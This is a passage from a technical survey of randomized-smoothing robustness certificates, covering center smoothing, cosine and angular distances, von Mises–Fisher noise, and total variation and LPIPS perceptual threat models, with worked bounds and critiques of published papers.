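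The factor 10 is therefore larger than necessary. The constant γ = 2 is exact for a path with two equal legs, but the legs in this proof have lengths √R and 2√R. For these, the relaxed inequality gives 2(R + 4R) = 10R, while the true maximum is 9R.

Cosine distance allows a further improvement, because the angle between two vectors is also a pseudometric. If θ is the angle for which R = 1 − cos θ, the smoothed output can turn by at most 3θ, so the certificate in cosine distance is 1 − cos(3θ), which equals R(3 − 2R)².

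| R | Relaxed inequality, 10R | Square root, 9R | Angle, 1 − cos(3θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 (vacuous) | 1.8 | 1.35 |
| 0.3 | vacuous | vacuous | 1.73 |

Cosine distance never exceeds 2, so a bound of 2 or more gives no information. The bound from the relaxed inequality reaches 2 at R = 0.2, the bound from the square root at R = 0.22, and the bound from the angle at R = 0.5. Kumar and Goldstein came close to this repair. In an appendix they certify the angle between output images with the factor 3, but in the main text they list cosine distance among the cases that need the relaxed inequality.

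A better centre would help more than a better inequality. For straight-line distance, known algorithms find a ball almost as small as the smallest possible one, and with such a centre 9R falls to about 4R. If the angle is also used, the bound at R = 0.2 would be 0.72 instead of 1.35. This is harder for LPIPS because the centre has to be an image, and the best point in activation space may not correspond to one.

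### Experiments with boxes and images

Kumar and Goldstein tested center smoothing on three kinds of output. For each attack size, they certified fifty random test inputs at 99% confidence and reported the median. Certifying each input took one to three minutes on a single graphics card. They also measured the smoothing error, the distance between the smoothed output and the original model's output on the same input.

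The first model was MTCNN, a pretrained face detector, which draws a box around each face in photographs from the CelebA dataset. The distance between two boxes was the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the ratio of the area of their overlap to the area of their union. It is a metric, so the factor is 3. For attacks of l2 size 0.1 to 0.5 and noise of half the attack size, the median ε₂ stayed below 0.2. So for at least half of the photographs, no such attack could reduce the ratio of overlap to union with the clean box below 80%.

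This requires a very stable detector. For a bound of 0.2, R must be below 0.067, so the noisy boxes have to overlap the returned box by more than 93%. At this noise level, with 10,000 samples for the certificate, all but about five of the noisy boxes must overlap it that much. The setting is also close to the limit of the method. For attacks larger than 2.01σ, the required fraction exceeds 1 and the procedure fails. A million samples would raise the limit to about 2.8σ.

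The second model was BigGAN, the picture generator with 128 input numbers that the attacker can change. The experiment used LPIPS as the distance, with the factor 10. The certified bound grew faster with the attack size than in the other experiments, although the smoothed pictures looked much like the originals. (The paper lists Δ as 0.8, but Δ cannot exceed 0.5, so 0.08 is a likely reading.) The attacks were small, with l2 sizes from 0.01 to 0.05. The usual input for such generators is a vector of 128 standard normal numbers, which has a typical length of about 11, so the largest attack moves it by less than half a percent of that length. With the square root, every certified bound in this experiment would be 10% smaller without any new computation.

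The third experiment used TVD on small images from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. One group of models compressed an image to 256 numbers and rebuilt it. Another group rebuilt an image from 256 random linear measurements, which the attacker altered. The attacks ranged from 0.2 to 1.0. In all three experiments, the smoothing error stayed well below the certified bound. Models trained without noise had larger errors and weaker certificates, but the certificates were still useful.

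In the plots from these experiments, each point on a curve belongs to a different smoothed model, because the noise grows in proportion to the attack size. For one model with fixed noise, ε₂ does not shrink to zero as the attack does. Even for a vanishingly small attack, R is the distance that covers slightly more than half of the noisy outputs, and the certificate is three times R.

### How loose the bound is

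In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) call center smoothing "excessively loose" for perceptual distances, which they attribute to the approximate triangle inequality. They also object to the computation needed to sample for every input, and instead build their own perceptual metric on a Lipschitz network.

The default settings run the model more than a million times per certificate, so the objection about compute is sound. The bound of 10R is also loose, but the relaxed triangle inequality accounts for only 1R of it, and taking the square root of the distance removes that. Using a sampled centre adds 5R. The remaining 4R is the factor of 2 for exact centres, squared because LPIPS is a squared distance. R can itself be large, because for strong attacks it has to cover nearly all of the noisy outputs.

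*Robustness Certification for Structured Prediction with General Inputs via Safe Region Modeling* (Shao, Wang and Yan, 2023) uses a semimetric on the outputs, a symmetric distance that need not obey the triangle inequality. According to Ghazanfari and colleagues, the method uses the same enclosing ball but labels each noisy output 1 if it falls inside and 0 otherwise. The ordinary certificate for classifiers then applies to this label.

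A guarantee about one fixed ball needs no triangle inequality and avoids the factors 3 and 10. If the ball holds 98.3% of the noisy outputs at x, it still holds at least 87% of them after an attack of size σ. However, this guarantee covers the noisy outputs as a group. At x', the deployed model has no record of where the ball around c was, and the centre it computes from its own samples may lie outside that ball. If the model instead returned one noisy output at random, that output would lie inside with probability at least 0.87. A firm bound on a computed centre again requires the second ball and the triangle inequality through y. Ghazanfari and colleagues also consider this method's bound loose.

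### Embeddings compared by cosine

Systems that recognize faces or voices usually turn each input into a vector of length 1, called an embedding, and compare embeddings by cosine or angle. Center smoothing can certify these embeddings, but averaging is also an option again, because no single outlier can move the average very far when every embedding has length 1.

Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, prove how stable the average is. Let g(x) be the mean of the embeddings of noisy copies of x. Then

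‖g(x) − g(x')‖₂ ≤ √(2/π) · ‖x − x'‖₂/σ,

where √(2/π) is about 0.8. The number of dimensions does not matter. To see why, project every embedding onto some fixed direction. This gives a number between −1 and 1, and Gaussian smoothing limits the slope of its average to 0.8/σ. Since this holds in every direction, it also holds in the direction in which g moves.

For small attacks, the average can give a far better cosine certificate than center smoothing. Suppose the noisy embeddings all have a cosine of 0.9 with their mean direction and scatter evenly around it in a space of many dimensions. Their mean g then has length 0.9. An attack of size σ/4 moves g by at most 0.2, which turns it by at most 12.8 degrees, a cosine distance of 0.025. Center smoothing returns one of the scattered embeddings, whose cosine with the others is only about 0.81, so R is about 0.19 and the certificate is 1.30,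 even with the angle repair. An exact centre would lower the certificate to 0.38. Center smoothing is better for large attacks when the noisy outputs agree closely, and for outputs that have no meaningful average.

Pautov and colleagues use the average for few-shot learning, in which a model has to recognize a class from one or a few examples. The mean embedding of these examples is the prototype of the class, and a new input receives the class of the nearest prototype. If g(x) is nearest to c₁, its distance to the boundary with another prototype c₂ is

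a = (‖g(x) − c₂‖₂² − ‖g(x) − c₁‖₂²) / (2‖c₁ − c₂‖₂).

The attacker has to move g by at least a to reach that boundary, which takes an input change of about 1.25aσ. The published formula and algorithm both divide by the square of ‖c₁ − c₂‖₂, which overstates the certified radius whenever the prototypes are less than 1 apart.

The experiments used 500 images from each of three datasets, including one of bird species, with noise of σ = 1. Certifying a bird image took 0.04 seconds with batches of 1,000 noisy copies and 4.7 seconds with batches of 100,000. The procedure abstained on 1.2% to 3.8% of images because it could not determine which prototype was nearest. The theorem is about l2 distance between embeddings, but according to the paper it also applies to cosine distance when the embeddings have length 1.

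In 2025, Korzh, Karimov and colleagues, in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, improved the radius. With prototypes of length 1, it becomes

σ · Φ⁻¹((1 + a)/2).

The quantity (1 + a)/2 is the average, under Gaussian noise, of a number between 0 and 1, so the exact certificate for classifiers applies to it. The older bound and the exact certificate give nearly the same radius for small margins. At a = 0.5 the radii are 0.63σ and 0.67σ respectively, and at a = 0.9 they are 1.13σ and 1.64σ. The older bound assumes the steepest possible slope all the way to the boundary, so it underestimates the radius in much the same way as the TV bound for classifiers.

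Korzh and colleagues note that cosine distance is as suitable as l2 here. When all prototypes have length 1, the squared l2 distance from g to a prototype is a constant minus twice their inner product, so the nearest prototype is also the one at the smallest angle. However, the attack is a change to the sound recording measured in l2.

Both theorems consider only the two nearest prototypes, which is not always safe. The decision boundary with the second-nearest prototype might be at distance 0.4, while the boundary with a third prototype, further away in another direction, is at 0.2. A sound certificate uses the smallest margin over all rival prototypes. This requires no further runs of the model, only a slightly stricter confidence level for each comparison.

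The speaker experiments used the VoxCeleb recordings of celebrities, with between 118 and more than 7,000 enrolled speakers. Most of the comparisons stop at l2 radii of 0.003 or 0.004. In a three-second clip with 16,000 values per second, each between −1 and 1, a change of 0.004 spread evenly over the clip alters each value by 0.00002. This is less than one step of 16-bit audio, so the certificates are valid but cover only extremely faint perturbations.

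Lipschitz networks can certify the same kind of output without sampling. *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, 2024) certifies a system that accepts two faces as the same person if the angle between their feature vectors is small enough. The certificate also covers people who were not in the training data, for whom no list of classes exists. The network has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the feature vector moves no further than the input does. The paper's certified radius is proportional to the length of the feature vector before normalization, because a longer vector has to move further to turn by the same angle. Turning a vector of length 10 by 20 degrees takes a move of at least 3.4, while turning one of length 1 takes only 0.34. Averaged embeddings also become short and easy to turn when the noisy embeddings point in different directions.

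### Outputs that fall into several groups

Averaging fails when a model has several reasonable answers. If a predictor expects an oncoming car either to turn left at once or to wait, the average of the two paths is one that no driver would take. Center smoothing would return one of the predicted paths. But if 10% of the predictions are for waiting, R must be large enough to include some of them whenever the attack size requires covering more than 90% of the outputs. This happens for an attack of size 2σ, but not for one of size σ, which requires covering only 87%.

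The method in *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the noisy predictions into clusters, discards the extreme values in each cluster and averages the rest. It then returns one of the cluster averages at random, with a probability equal to that cluster's share of the predictions. The certificate is a set of boxes, one per cluster, with a lower bound on the probability that the returned prediction lies in one of them after any l2 attack up to a given size. The paper derives this bound by applying the Gaussian argument to the probability of each cluster and each box. The bound doesn't require a triangle inequality because the boxes are fixed regions.

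On data from a driving simulator, they let a car proceed whenever the predictor was at least 95% sure that the other car would wait. In 200 situations, this produced a risky decision 2.5% of the time with clustering, 7.5% with plain averaging and 16.5% with a trimmed average, which discards extreme values. They also tested a drone controller that can steer around obstacles on either side. In one simulation of 100 flights, the clustered controller crashed 10 times, the original 36 times and the trimmed average 41 times, because averaging the two routes sends the drone towards the obstacle between them. These results are measured, and the certificate covers only a single command from the controller, not a whole flight.

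The guarantee also requires the same clusters for every input near x, but the algorithm builds them from noisy copies of the input it receives. A deployed system that receives x' would build its clusters from noisy copies of x', which the theorem does not cover. The method also has difficulty with groups that boxes cannot separate cleanly, and its bounds can weaken as the number of clusters grows.

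Models that answer in words can be smoothed without an output distance. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) ask the same question about many noisy copies of an image and use a second language model to group the answers that mean the same. Each group counts as a class, the largest group wins the vote, and the usual l2 radius applies to the image. The same approach works if the second model only sorts answers into harmful and harmless.

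The authors prove that the certificate holds as long as the second model's error rate is below one half, but their proof assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions. Suppose instead that only 45% of the answers are harmless, and that the second model mistakes a fifth of the harmful ones for harmless but makes no other errors. It would count 56% as harmless, so the procedure would certify a harmless majority even though most of the answers are harmful. The certificate would be valid for the second model's verdict, but not for the actual harmfulness of the answers.

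Grouping answers by meaning also depends on a form of the triangle inequality. If equivalent answers are at distance 0 and all others at distance 1, the inequality requires that if a is equivalent to b and b to c, then a is equivalent to c. Judgements of similar meaning can violate this, because a chain of small rewordings may end in a different claim. The groups and the size of the winning vote then depend on the order in which the answers arrive.

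## Cosine and angular distance on the input

Cosine distance is the easiest to certify of the three input distances that Kumar and Goldstein left open. The attacker may replace x with any x' that points in nearly the same direction. Gaussian smoothing can certify robustness to this attack, but only with an extra step before the noise is added. Whether the certificate is large enough to be useful depends on the kind of input.

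### Why an l2 certificate covers no cosine ball

The vectors within cosine distance c of x form a cone with its tip at the origin, its axis through x, and a half-angle θ satisfying 1 − cos θ = c. The cone is unbounded, because every positive multiple of x is at cosine distance zero from x. The l2 ball that Gaussian noise on x certifies is bounded, so it cannot contain the cone.

Restricting pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 makes the cone finite, but it is still far too long for a certified l2 ball to cover. A 224 by 224 colour photograph, read as a vector, has a length of about 200. Halving every pixel value leaves its direction unchanged but moves it an l2 distance of about 100. Dimming the photograph by only about 0.3% moves it 0.641, the certified radius from the earlier example.

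### Normalize first, then add noise

The solution is to remove the length before smoothing:

1. Divide x by its length to get a unit vector u.
2. Draw noisy copies of u, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every coordinate.
3. Run the base classifier, trained on noisy unit vectors, on each copy and return the most common answer.
4. Compute the l2 radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) as usual, and report R²/2 as the certified cosine distance.

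The last step holds because two unit vectors u and v satisfy ‖u − v‖₂² = 2 − 2u·v, so vectors at cosine distance c are √(2c) apart. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, R is 0.641, so the certificate covers cosine distances up to 0.205, or angles up to 37.4 degrees. Normalization maps all positive multiples of x to the same u, so the certificate covers the whole cone around x.

| σ | p_A = 0.75 | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 |
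|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.057 (19.4°) | 0.205 (37.4°) | 0.677 (71.1°) |
| 0.1 | 0.0023 (3.9°) | 0.0082 (7.3°) | 0.027 (13.4°) |
| 0.02 | 0.00009 (0.8°) | 0.0003 (1.5°) | 0.0011 (2.7°) |

Each entry gives the certified cosine distance, with the angle in brackets. Dividing σ by 5 divides the cosine distance by 25, so angles better show how much protection remains.

In the TV condition, this noise has ψ(c) = 2Φ(√(c/2)/σ) − 1, which is proportional to √c when c is small. No useful noise can have a ψ that shrinks faster than this as c approaches 0, as shown earlier by cutting an arc into small steps. The same conversion lets center smoothing certify models with structured outputs against a cosine attack of size c, provided the input is normalized and the l2 limit ε₁ is set to √(2c).

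The bound is tight for this noise. For any unit vector v further than R from u, Cohen and colleagues' flat-boundary classifier has different smoothed answers at u and v. Enlarging the cone requires different noise or more knowledge of the base classifier. For example, a base classifier that ignores the length of the noisy vector has decision regions that are cones. For v just outside the certified cone, the worst-case flat boundary does not pass through the origin, so this classifier cannot have that boundary and its true radius is somewhat larger.

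### A scale-invariant base classifier is not enough

When noise is added to the raw input, the smoothed classifier can still depend on the input's length, even if the base classifier f ignores it. If f gives the same answer for z and λz, then f(λx + ε) = f(x + ε/λ), so smoothing λx with noise σ is the same as smoothing x with noise σ/λ. An attacker can therefore raise the effective noise by shrinking the input.

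For example, suppose f classifies vectors in a plane, answering A for every vector within 30 degrees of the positive horizontal axis and B for all others. With σ = 1, f almost always answers A when noise is added to a vector of length 10 along that axis. For a vector of length 0.1 along the same axis, f answers A only about 19% of the time, because the noise makes the vector's direction nearly random. The smoothed classifier therefore answers A for the long vector and B for the short one, although their cosine distance is zero.

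Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022), in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, warn that a smoothed classifier need not share the invariances of its base classifier. They prove that Gaussian smoothing preserves invariance to rotations, reflections, translations and reorderings of a set of points. Unlike rescaling, these transformations preserve all distances between inputs. They also show that if the smoothed classifier is invariant to a group of transformations, applying every transformation in the group to every certified point can enlarge the certified region. Normalizing the input before adding noise makes the smoothed classifier invariant to rescaling, so a certified patch of unit vectors extends to the full cone of their positive multiples.

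A designer can also scale the noise instead of the input. If f's output does not depend on the length of its input, adding noise of standard deviation σ‖x‖ to the raw x gives the same votes as normalizing x and then adding noise of standard deviation σ.

### What normalization costs

The classifier cannot use any information in the length of x. *von Mises-Fisher Loss* (2021) measured how well the length of an image's embedding, before any normalization, separates correct from incorrect predictions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, networks trained with a cosine-based loss scored 0.93 on MNIST, 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 on CIFAR-100, a harder set with a hundred classes. The MNIST digits with the shortest embeddings were noisy or oddly written. These networks choose a class by direction, so normalization removes a good indicator of confidence without changing the predicted class.

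A defender who needs the input vector's length can add separate noise to it. *STAMP* (2026), which hides private words in a text by adding noise to their embeddings, describes a version that adds independent noise to the length and the direction. The same combination would give a certificate against an attacker whose changes to the length and the angle are each limited.

Normalization is also unstable near the zero vector. A change of l2 size δ can turn x by as much as arcsin(δ/‖x‖), so a change of 0.006 can turn a vector of length 0.01 by 37 degrees. The cosine certificate remains valid because it is defined by angle, but for short vectors it gives little protection against an attacker whose changes are bounded in l2. The zero vector has no direction, so the system has to reject it.

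This problem arises in LipSim (Ghazanfari et al.), which normalizes the embedding computed by a Lipschitz network. Normalization cannot increase the distance between two vectors if both have length at least 1, so LipSim abstains on any embedding shorter than that. It also adds a constant vector before normalizing, which is meant to lengthen the embeddings. Every image in the test data met the length requirement.

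The largest drawback is that the normalized image requires much less noise. The noise has a typical length of σ√D in D dimensions, which is 194 for the colour photograph in the earlier example at σ = 0.5. The original image had length 200, but the normalized image has length 1, so keeping the same ratio requires reducing σ to 0.0025. At p_A = 0.9, the certificate then covers a cosine distance of 0.000005, or an angle of 0.18 degrees. In pixel units, this is about the old l2 radius of 0.641, extended to every rescaled copy of the image.

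However, comparing lengths exaggerates the damage, because most of the noise is irrelevant to any particular decision. The best classifier for telling whether a noisy vector came from u or v uses only its position along the line through the two. The noise along that line has standard deviation σ in any number of dimensions, so if u and v are a distance s apart, the classifier is right with probability Φ(s/(2σ)). With σ = 0.5, it tells two perpendicular unit vectors apart 92% of the time.

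The task gets harder with more classes. The best classifier is right 67% of the time with ten mutually perpendicular directions, but only 12% of the time with a thousand. At 12%, the usual procedure abstains because p_A is below one half. Bounding the runner-up's probability separately, at about 0.09%, would still give R = 0.49, or 28 degrees. These figures assume that each class is a single known direction, whereas photographs of dogs point in many different directions.

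### Pixels and embeddings

Cosine distance is a poor measure of similarity on raw pixels. For a photograph whose pixel values have a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.27, a blank grey image is only 31 degrees away, and an unrelated photograph with the same mean and standard deviation is about 43 degrees away.

A certificate of 37.4 degrees would therefore cover the blank grey image. If photographs from two classes both had such a certificate, the classifier would have to assign the grey image two different classes. No training method or kind of noise can overcome this contradiction.

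Yet harmless changes can turn the image vector by a large angle. In the earlier example of an image that is black on the left and white on the right, shifting the contents by one pixel turns the vector by 5.4 degrees, thirty times the 0.18 degrees that the usual amount of noise certifies. Subtracting each image's mean before normalizing would remove the problem with the grey image, but small shifts would still produce large angles.

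Cosine distance makes far more sense between embeddings, which face-recognition systems already compare by angle. *Harmonizing Geometry and Uncertainty* (2025) notes that the angle between face embeddings reflects changes in pose, expression and lighting. DreamSim, a perceptual distance that Ghazanfari and colleagues study, is the cosine distance between combined embeddings from three image encoders. Normalizing the embeddings removes no information that these systems use, because they already ignore length. Embeddings also have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, far fewer than a photograph.

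A cosine certificate on the embedding applies directly if the attacker can alter the embedding itself, for example in a stored database. It is not enough against an attacker who alters the image, because an invisible change to the pixels can rotate the embedding by a large angle. Ghazanfari and colleagues attacked DreamSim and produced pairs of images that look identical but whose DreamSim distance is as large as that between pictures of different things.

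Protection against image attacks requires a second certificate, for the encoder. *Feature-Space Smoothing* provides a lower bound on the cosine between the clean features of an image and the smoothed features after an l2 attack. If this bound is 0.8, the attacked embedding stays within a cosine distance of 0.2 of the clean one. A later classifier with a certified cosine distance of 0.205 at the clean embedding is then guaranteed to give the same prediction for both. For an image attack of size σ/4, where σ is now the noise level on the pixels, the bound reaches 0.8 if the features of noisy images have an average cosine of at least 0.87 with the clean features. The encoder and the classifier each need their own noise samples, and their failure probabilities add.

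### Noise that stays on the sphere

Gaussian noise moves a unit vector off the sphere of unit vectors. The von Mises–Fisher distribution instead draws random unit vectors y around a central direction u, with density

C(κ) · exp(κ u·y).

A larger κ concentrates the draws more closely around u. The constant C(κ) is the same for every u, as *Conditional Predictive Sufficient Statistics for Visual Representation Learning* (2026) also notes in using the distribution to train an image model. This makes an exact certificate possible:

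1. For two directions u and v, the ratio of the densities at y is exp(κ(u − v)·y). It depends on y only through (u − v)·y.
2. By the Neyman–Pearson argument, the worst base classifier answers A wherever (u − v)·y exceeds some threshold. This region is a cap of the sphere, centred on the direction w of u − v.
3. Choose the threshold t so that w·y exceeds t with probability p_A under the noise around u.
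4. Compute the probability of the same cap under the noise around v. By symmetry, it equals the probability that w·y is below −t under the noise around u.
5. Start with an angle of zero between u and v, and increase it until the probability in step 4 falls to one half. This is the certified angle.

The calculation needs only the distribution of w·y, which depends on u and v only through the angle between them. In 512 dimensions with p_A = 0.9, noise with κ = 45 certifies an angle of about 37 degrees, the same as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5. A typical noisy vector is 85 degrees from u under either kind of noise (measuring only direction in the Gaussian case). Keeping the noisy vectors on the sphere therefore doesn't avoid the large distortion that smoothing causes in high dimensions.

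Privacy researchers have already studied such noise. Weggenmann (2023), in *Differential Privacy for Sequential and Directional Data*, develops "directional privacy" for data such as times of day and geographic locations. *Bayes' capacity as a measure for reconstruction attacks in federated learning* (2024) credits Weggenmann and colleagues with proving that, under von Mises–Fisher noise, the probability of any event differs by at most a factor of e^(κθ) between two directions at an angle θ. *STAMP* proves a slightly stronger version that replaces the angle with the straight-line distance ‖u − v‖₂. Reimherr, Bharath and Soto (2021), in *Differential Privacy Over Riemannian Manifolds*, extend Laplace noise, whose density falls exponentially with distance, to general curved spaces.

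The smoothing certificates from these guarantees are weak in high dimensions. As before, p_A = 0.9 allows a factor of up to 5. With κ = 45, the factor reaches 5 at a distance of 0.036, or 2 degrees, compared with 37 degrees for the exact calculation. The gap again arises because the guarantees must hold for every y, including the worst case, where y lies exactly along u − v.

*STAMP* also shows how much meaning survives such noise. It adds noise to the 768-dimensional embedding of each word, with less for words that matter to the task, and then replaces the word with the one whose embedding is nearest by cosine to the noisy embedding. A news-topic classifier was right on 92% of the original texts, 54% of those altered with κ between 50 and 450, and 80% of those altered with κ between 250 and 650. Smoothing a single embedding with κ = 350 would certify about 6 degrees at p_A = 0.9. The classifier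 had trained only on unaltered text, so training on noisy text might improve its accuracy on the altered texts.

Dividing each noisy vector by its length puts it on the sphere and keeps the Gaussian certificate valid, because processing after the noise cannot weaken the certificate. Discarding every draw that falls outside a chosen set can invalidate it, as Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) show in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*. In one of their examples, the input is a single number, σ is 1, and the classifier keeps only draws below −1 or above 1 and labels them by sign. For the input −0.1, 57.6% of the kept draws are negative, which gives a radius of 0.191 under the usual formula. But the smoothed classifier's prediction changes at 0, only 0.1 away.

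Khilji and colleagues prove that discarding draws is safe when the retained set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A thin shell around the sphere is not convex, so this result does not cover keeping only draws of nearly unit length. For non-convex sets, Khilji and colleagues include the discarded draws in the total when computing probabilities, which gives a radius of exactly 0.1 in the example. The cap calculation needs no such correction because it uses the density of the spherical noise itself.

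### What researchers have published

There appears to be no published smoothing certificate for a cosine ball on the input, although everything needed to derive one is standard. Some papers have titles that suggest such a certificate but do not provide one. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) varies the shape of the noise in flat space and certifies robustness in l_p norms. *Riemannian data-dependent randomized smoothing for neural networks certification* (2022) uses the geometry of the family of normal distributions rather than placing the inputs on a sphere.

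Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) report the nearest experiment in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*. They added noise to image embeddings from CLIP, a model that places images and captions in one vector space, and checked whether the correct caption still ranked first. The benchmark includes misleading captions in which security-related words replace some of the nouns. With equal Gaussian noise in every direction, the correct caption ranked first for 35% of images at σ = 0.02, 9% at σ = 0.05 and 3% at σ = 0.1.

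For embeddings of length 1, noise with σ = 0.1 would certify only 7.3 degrees at p_A = 0.9. A larger certificate needs more noise, and retrieval fails well before the certificate becomes large. The scores of captions a and b differ by u·(a − b), and the noise changes this difference by a random amount with standard deviation σ‖a − b‖₂. Two captions that differ in one noun can have nearly equal scores, so a little noise is enough to reverse their order. A classifier with a few widely separated classes could tolerate much more noise.

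Niazi and colleagues reduce the damage by shaping the noise to match the variation among neighbouring embeddings. At a nominal σ of 0.1, the correct caption still ranks first for 42% of images. The shaped noise is smaller in most directions, so the same σ does not mean the same amount of noise. The method also certifies an ellipsoid around the embedding instead of a cosine ball.

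## Distances defined by a feature map: total variation and perceptual distance

Normalizing a vector before adding noise is one case of a more general method. Take a feature map φ, a function that turns every input into a vector, and define the distance between two inputs as

d(x, x') = ‖φ(x) − φ(x')‖

for some norm. As with normalized vectors, a smoothed classifier can certify d directly by adding noise to φ(x) instead of x and using a base classifier trained on noisy feature vectors. The noise has to suit the norm, such as Gaussian noise for l2 or uniform noise for l1.

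The standard certificate guarantees the same answer for every feature vector within R of φ(x). If d(x, x') is less than R, then φ(x') is one of these vectors, so R is also a certified radius in the distance d. The argument needs no limit on how fast φ changes, so φ can be a large neural network. However, the base classifier must receive nothing about x except the noisy φ(x). If it also received the pixels, an attacker could change whatever φ ignores without increasing d(x, x').

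TVD and perceptual distance, the two input distances that remain from Kumar and Goldstein's question, both have this form.

### Total variation distance

For TVD, φ(x) lists the difference between each pixel and its neighbours to the right and below, separately for each colour channel. TVD is the l1 norm of the change in this list. Suppose the smoothed classifier adds independent noise, uniform between −λ and λ, to every difference. This noise has width 2λ, so the earlier bound for uniform noise gives ψ(t) = t/(2λ) and a certified radius of

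R = λ(2p_A − 1).

With λ = 1 and p_A = 0.9, R is 0.8, which is very small. An interior pixel has four neighbours, so changing one of its colour values by 0.2 (51 grey levels) changes four differences by 0.2 each, for a total of 0.8, the whole radius. For comparison, a CIFAR-10-sized colour checkerboard and its negative are 11,532 apart, twice the maximum that Kumar and Goldstein state.

A uniform change over a wide area adds less TVD per pixel, because only the border of the changed area counts. Raising a 50 by 50 square of one channel by one grey level alters 2,500 values but only 200 differences between neighbouring pixels, for a TVD of 0.78. Small movements of sharp edges produce a much larger TVD. Shifting the contents of the earlier black-and-white image by one pixel gives a TVD of 448, which is 560 times the certified radius. Kumar and Goldstein call total variation a good measure of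 perceptual similarity, but here it does worse than l2, for which the same shift was about 23 times the certified radius.

Gaussian noise may be the better choice even for TVD. Uniform noise with λ = 1 has a standard deviation of 0.58. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation, added to the differences, certifies an l2 radius of 0.74 for the change in the differences at p_A = 0.9. TVD is the l1 norm of that change, which is never smaller than the l2 norm, so 0.74 is also a TVD radius. At p_A = 0.99, the radius is 1.34 for Gaussian noise and 0.98 for uniform noise. The region certified with Gaussian noise also contains many images with a far larger TVD. For example, if one half of a 224 by 224 grey-scale image is raised by 12 levels, the TVD is 10.5, but the l2 norm of the change in the differences is 0.70.

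A classifier that reads only differences cannot detect overall brightness or tint, because adding a constant to one or more color channels leaves every difference unchanged. A designer can restore this information by appending each channel's average, with its own noise, to φ(x). The certificate then bounds the combined change in the differences and averages, and only identical images are at distance zero.

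The noisy differences also no longer correspond to any image. In a real image, the signed differences around any 2 by 2 block of pixels sum to zero, because a path around the block ends at the pixel where it started. A 224 by 224 channel has 99,904 differences, but this constraint leaves only 50,175 of them free to vary independently. Adding independent noise to every difference violates the constraint in almost every block.

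The base classifier therefore needs a different kind of input. It could read the horizontal and vertical differences directly, as six channels instead of three, or first reconstruct the image whose differences are closest to the noisy ones. Reconstruction happens after the noise is added, so it cannot weaken the certificate. For λ = 1, the reconstructed image has noise with a standard deviation of about 0.63 per pixel on a 0-to-1 scale. This noise forms blotches of all sizes instead of fine grain, so the classifier would have to train on images that contain it.

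### LPIPS as a threat model

LPIPS replaces neighbour differences with the inner activations of a neural network, usually one trained to classify photographs. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run both images through the fixed network and record the activations at several layers.
2. At each position in each layer, scale the vector of activations to length 1.
3. Divide the vectors in layer l by √(H_l W_l), where H_l and W_l are the height and width of the layer, so that large layers do not dominate.
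4. Join all the results into one long vector φ(x), and take the straight-line distance between φ(x) and φ(x').

The original version also multiplies each channel by a weight learned from human judgements.

Papers use the name LPIPS for both this distance and its square. Kumar and Goldstein use the squared form, but only the unsquared form obeys the ordinary triangle inequality. A radius of 0.5 in the unsquared form is 0.25 in the squared form, so readers need to know which form each paper uses to compare figures. All LPIPS figures below are unsquared.

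LPIPS is closely related to cosine distance. Without the learned weights, its square is twice the sum over layers of the cosine distance averaged over positions. With five layers, an LPIPS of 0.5 corresponds to an average cosine distance of 0.025, or an angle of about 13 degrees at each position.

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) propose LPIPS as a threat model. They argue that a defence should cover every change people cannot perceive. No formula describes that set, so they use all images within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original.

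A study tested this substitute by showing people pairs of images, each made up of a photograph and an attacked copy of it. Each image appeared for one second, with a quarter-second blank between them, and the viewer said whether the two were the same. The study collected about 14,000 answers on seven kinds of attack. When LPIPS used activations from AlexNet, an early image classifier, the average LPIPS distance of an attack had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed it. Even with an untrained network, LPIPS gave a better correlation than l2 distance.

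Laidlaw and colleagues then trained networks on adversarial examples found within an LPIPS limit. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the best of these networks classified 32.5% of images correctly under the worst of five other attacks, including l2 and l∞ changes, small spatial distortions and recolouring. The figure was 12.3% after training on l2 attacks and 0.5% after training on l∞ attacks, so LPIPS training gave some protection against unseen attacks. The same network did much worse against LPIPS attacks, which it was trained to resist, and classified only 2.4% of images correctly under the strongest one tested. None of these figures is a guarantee, because a stronger attack could lower them.

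### The first LPIPS certificates

In *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, Voráček and Hein (2022) give what they believe are the first certificates against attackers limited by LPIPS distance. Their method does not use smoothing. A nearest prototype classifier learns several feature vectors, called prototypes, for each class and gives an input the class of the nearest prototype. Voráček and Hein place the prototypes in the space of LPIPS features computed by AlexNet.

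The basic certificate follows from the triangle inequality. Let a be the distance from φ(x) to the nearest prototype of the correct class, and b the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. An attack of LPIPS size r can increase a by at most r and reduce b by at most r, so the predicted class cannot change while r is less than (b − a)/2. If a = 0.6 and b = 1.0, the certified radius is 0.2.

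This bound holds for any symmetric distance that obeys the triangle inequality, but Euclidean distance allows a better one. The points equally far from two prototypes w and w' form a flat boundary, and the distance from φ(x) to that boundary is

(b² − a²) / (2‖w − w'‖₂).

If the two prototypes in the example are 1.0 apart, this gives 0.32. The certificate uses the smallest such value over all rival prototypes.

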